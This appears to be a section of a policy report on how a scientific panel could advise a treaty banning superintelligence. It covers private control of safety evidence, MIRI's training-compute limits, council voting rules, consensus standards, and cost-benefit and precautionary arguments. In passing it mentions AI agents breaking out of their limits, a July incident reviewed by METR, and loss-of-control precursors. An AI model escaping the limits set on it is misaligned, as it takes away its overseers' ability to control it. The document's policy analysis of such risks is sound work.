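Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies design most safety tests of their own systems, and government specialists mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel cannot change this, because its mandate is to analyse existing research and it cannot demand a company's records.

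After the July incident, OpenAI opened some of its records to the safety groups METR and Redwood Research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was meant to be brief and to answer a set list of questions, not to search fully for the causes. METR had been open about this limit. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, which makes them more believable than a favourable report would have been, but outsiders still cannot tell what the rest of the records contain.

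The ozone and seismic panels had similar difficulties. CFC manufacturers paid for research, and the Hardtack data came from only one side's bombs. But any competent laboratory could remeasure a reaction rate, and seismometers in many countries recorded the larger explosions. By contrast, only OpenAI can rerun an unreleased OpenAI model. Researchers can freely examine models whose developers publish the weights, but the most capable systems are usually closed.

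Selective access can distort the evidence in either direction. Developers have a commercial reason not to disclose failures, which would make incidents look rarer than they are. Safety researchers look for failures and tend to publish the most striking, which would make laboratory results look worse than ordinary behaviour. A panel cannot assume that these errors cancel out. European Union rules will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which should improve the count of events but will not provide the number of trials.

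With that number, a panel could calculate how often agents break out of their limits per million runs, and whether the rate rises or falls as METR's horizons grow. That would be a full observational record, with events, trials and a trend, and developers could provide most of it from logs they already keep. Premise 2 is therefore wrong about precursors, for which much of the missing data exists but is private. It still holds for superintelligence, and a panel would have to argue for continuity before applying the rate to a system far beyond any in the record.

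## How a panel could advise before the record exists

A treaty to halt superintelligence would need scientific advice on three questions: whether the danger is credible, where to set the limit on AI development, and when governments could safely lift that limit. A panel can show that the danger is credible by describing one plausible route to disaster, and it can help to set the limit by measuring existing systems. It would have to find that every route was closed, including routes nobody had thought of, before advising governments to lift the limit. Premise 3, that only an observational record can give a panel authority, is therefore stronger for the decision to end a halt than for the decision to start one.

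### Showing that the danger is credible

A panel that calls a danger credible has to describe a mechanism, report which parts of it researchers have observed, and say how far specialists disagree about the rest. The ozone panels and the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria both did this without a record of harm. The UN panel on AI has done much of this for loss of control over AI, using precursors as evidence.

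The UN panel has been least clear about disagreement among its own members. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a different design before the panel existed. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the main report by consensus and include every credible position. A council of 40 states could change the wording only by a two-thirds majority, though any state could add a dissenting footnote. A separate working group would try to agree on a definition of risk that covered loss of control, and would suggest thresholds for judging it.

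### A limit on computation

The most detailed proposal for a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Scher and his co-authors work. They would prefer to limit capability, but use training computation as a proxy because a dangerous system might be impossible to contain by the time anyone could test it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has these rules:

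- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must report it in advance and accept monitoring.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

A run of 10²² FLOP would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. Those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that amount of compute by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

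According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each by 2025, while the agreement's upper limit is 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is low partly because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, so any limit could be too high. The limit also needs a margin for better algorithms, which have reduced the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three a year, and perhaps faster recently. At that rate, in about two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The draft restricts research on algorithms for the same reason.

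Even without observing a superintelligence, a panel could measure what models trained with different amounts of computation can do and how quickly the computation needed for a given capability is falling. If negotiators set the limit on training computation within the range developers have already explored, they don't have to estimate where the danger begins. MIRI says that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. But models trained with well over 10²⁴ FLOP have not caused a global catastrophe either, so the same evidence would support a higher limit. The size of the safety margin depends on how much risk people will accept, so a panel should leave that choice to governments.

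*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, started with the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Because algorithms have improved since then, that limit now allows more capable models, so any treaty of this kind needs a way to revise its limit.

### Who could change the limit, and how fast

An earlier version of MIRI's agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions set the same limits but give different people control over them.

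| | Book draft | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, which may add others |
| Emergency change to a limit | The head of the technical body can make one at once, for 30 days | The same |
| Keeping the change after 30 days | Needs a majority of council members voting | Needs every council member's agreement |
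| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Amending the main text | Any party can block it | Needs every council member's agreement |

Under the book draft, ten council members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could keep an emergency change in force. The later agreement lets a single government end such a change. For example, if the technical staff discovered that a new method had cut the computation needed for a dangerous model to a tenth and lowered the limit to match, either Washington or Beijing could restore the old limit a month later.

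Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. It does protect against that, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. A treaty could use different rules for tightening and relaxing, so that one council member could keep a stricter limit in force but every member would have to agree to relax it. The Montreal Protocol already lets a qualified majority tighten its limits for all parties.

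In both versions, the technical body may test any model trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. It would also watch for new ways of prompting old models, which can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. A full review conference would meet every three years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the research restrictions, the computation needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold between conferences, so most revisions would depend on the technical body.

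This body would not be a treaty panel as defined here, because it could change the rules as well as assess the evidence. It would also keep the details of its tests secret unless its head decided that releasing them might reduce the chance of human extinction. People could learn how to produce a dangerous ability from a published test of it. But if the details were secret, outside scientists could not check the results, and governments would need those scientists' agreement before they could lift the ban with any confidence.

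### What could produce a "broad scientific consensus"

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 makes that agreement a formal condition. Its full wording, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, requires both scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organisers' polling found 64% support for this position and 5% for the status quo. Nobody has specified how to measure the scientific consensus.

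The Statement requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it could be. They would have to trust the method and also expect every developer to use it properly. The second judgment requires predicting what companies and governments will do, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that. Scher and colleagues cover both the method and its use in their list of possible conditions for ending the halt. The list includes years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. It also includes strong controls on misuse and a single development project under international monitoring.

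To reach a consensus on the risk from superintelligence, scientists would have to rely on theory and on results from weaker systems, because trials alone could not provide enough evidence. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a superintelligence has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would require building about 3,000 superintelligences without a single catastrophe.

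Before developers trained each new system, safety researchers could publish what they expected their methods to achieve and where they expected them to fail, and the panel could then score the predictions. A long run of correct predictions, across systems of very different sizes, would suggest that the researchers understood why their methods worked. It would not prove that the understanding extended to superintelligence. The decoupling calculations, for example, fitted the Sterling test but failed for the larger explosion at Azgir.

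A treaty would also have to define a "broad" consensus. Suppose 90% of specialists put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the other 10% put it at 20%. The average estimate is about 2%, nearly all of it from the minority, even though most people would call this a broad consensus that the system is safe. A panel that reported only the majority view would hide the most important part of the disagreement. If the parties agreed in advance on the tests a safety method had to pass and on how much dissent would block a decision, they would have less room to argue about the standard once large profits depended on it.

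A permanent ban avoids the problem because no one has to decide when to lift it. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose one in the United States (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). But developers have less reason to produce evidence if no evidence can lift the ban, and a later government that wanted to repeal it would have no agreed safety standard to apply.

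### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is likely to be for superintelligence. MIRI's draft puts the burden on developers. If someone exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that the aim was to create superintelligence. A developer who exceeded them to build a better translation program would still be in violation.

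MIRI justifies this caution by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff. A driver who knows the cliff is there, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should brake hard. Opponents can object that the driver knows there is a cliff, whereas people disagree about whether AI development leads to one. They can also object that braking does the driver very little harm, while a long halt could delay medical treatments and economic growth for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about legitimacy applies here too.

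If governments require strong evidence of danger to adopt a ban and strong evidence of safety to lift it, inconclusive evidence will prevent a new ban but leave an existing one in place. Governments that foresee this may hesitate to join.

An expiry date would reduce their worry. If a ban lapsed after ten years unless the parties renewed it, its supporters would have to make their case again. The book's draft treaty has unlimited duration. A state may leave after a year's notice, but must first surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Supporters of a ban have a reason to prefer unlimited duration, because a government that wanted to build superintelligence could wait for an expiry date.

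### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the probability. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, *C* the cost of the catastrophe and *H* the cost of halting. If a halt would remove the whole risk, it is worthwhile when

*pC* > *H*

The next table assumes that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. It expresses the harm done by a halt as a number of lives lost, including those lost because new treatments arrive late. The three values for that harm are invented, because nobody has a reliable estimate. The first two probabilities are the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the third is the figure that Scher and colleagues use.

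| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | If halting costs 8 million lives | If it costs 80 million | If it costs 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 30 million | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| 3% (AI experts) | 240 million | Halt | Halt | Continue |
| 10% (Scher and colleagues) | 800 million | Halt | Halt | Halt |

In the middle column, the decision changes at a probability of 1%, between the two groups' medians. A panel could not settle the decision by choosing the more expert group, because the superforecasters had better forecasting records and the AI experts knew more about AI. A panel that relied on surveys would also have to choose among conflicting estimates. Scher and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.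 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*.

The formula also overstates the benefit of a halt, because some risk would remain. A government might train a banned system in secret, or the danger might return unchanged when the halt ended. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe despite a halt, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*C* > *H*. If a halt reduced the risk only from the AI experts' 3% to 2.5%, it would save an expected 40 million lives, which would not justify a loss of 80 million.

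Counting future generations has the opposite effect. If a catastrophe also prevented the births of a hundred times as many people, and those lives counted equally, a halt would be the better choice under the middle column's assumptions whenever *p* exceeded 0.01%. The result then depends mainly on how much people value future lives, which a panel has no authority to decide. But the panel can publish the probability at which the decision changes under each set of assumptions, so that governments can see whether they disagree about the risk or about values.

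### Precaution and the objection that it can justify any ban

Some people would act without calculating expected costs. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* against waiting for another warning shot. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that no technical solution in sight would keep people in control of such systems. Both arguments are versions of the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to the environment. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle suits a danger with no observational record because it does not require proof before governments act.

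The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it can justify banning anything. Someone can imagine a disastrous outcome for almost any new technology, and if the disaster is bad enough, even a tiny probability seems to demand a ban. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, since regulation creates dangers of its own. For example, a superintelligence might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, so the strong version would forbid both building it and banning it, which gives no guidance.

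One reply is to apply the precautionary principle only to credible threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version for cases where people have little basis for assigning probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face an outcome they could not accept. Dropping a pencil would not meet these conditions. Superintelligence more plausibly meets the first and third, but the second is disputed because people who expect AI to cure major diseases care a great deal about the gains.

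Another reply is to test the ban by the same standard. As a last resort, MIRI's draft agreement would allow states to sabotage or bomb facilities that were building superintelligence, including those in countries that had never signed. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a nuclear war, which is also a credible catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that clear rules would deter violations and make force less likely. They also admit that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think an unrestricted race would create more. A panel asked about the dangers of superintelligence should also be asked about the risks of war and authoritarian abuse under a ban.

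Supporters of a halt can still argue that extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can lift a ban. This is the strongest part of the precautionary case, but people who die waiting for a delayed treatment are also lost for good, and the ban itself might prove hard to lift. The argument supports preserving the ability to stop, even if governments are not ready to do so. Scher and colleagues propose starting with modest steps such as tracking AI chips, sharing information about powerful systems and testing verification methods. These steps would sacrifice much less than a halt, so a much smaller probability of catastrophe would justify them.

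### Whether a halt would freeze the evidence

A halt might also prevent scientists from collecting the evidence needed to end it. They cannot observe how a more capable system behaves, or whether a safety method works on it, if nobody may train one. Some critics would rather slow development under supervision than stop it, partly because safety researchers could use more capable models as tools as well as study them. The history of the test ban gives their argument some support, because seismologists learned to monitor underground explosions from tests that a complete ban would have prevented.

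MIRI's draft would leave researchers many models to study. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft would let people keep using them. Researchers could examine the models' internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour and train them further within the 10²³ FLOP limit. The technical body could also approve larger runs for safety evaluations. Most of the experiments in the previous section used existing models, and a halt would give scientists time to repeat and extend that work before newer models replaced the current ones.

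A halt could even make forecasting easier. Scaling laws assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are now improving rapidly. MIRI suggests that if a halt stopped those improvements, researchers might be able to make some solid predictions about what models trained with more computation could do.

The reply is convincing about precursors, but not about dangers that appear only above some level of capability. The restrictions on algorithms could also hinder safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it more capable too. The technical body would have to decide which experiments to allow, and a cautious official could block useful ones.

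A treaty could instead raise the limit in small steps once the parties had agreed on tests. If each step tripled the permitted computation, seven steps would raise the limit from 10²⁴ to more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Researchers would publish predictions before each step, and the panel would compare them with the results before governments allowed the next. A record would then form under supervision. Scher and colleagues would object that nobody knows which step would produce a system that could not be stopped.

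Seven steps without a disaster would also be weak evidence by themselves. Even if every step carried the same risk, the exact 95% upper bound on the risk of the next one would be about 35%. More capable systems may well be more dangerous, so the risk could be rising. A panel could responsibly recommend another step only if researchers had correctly predicted the earlier results and could explain why their methods should keep working.
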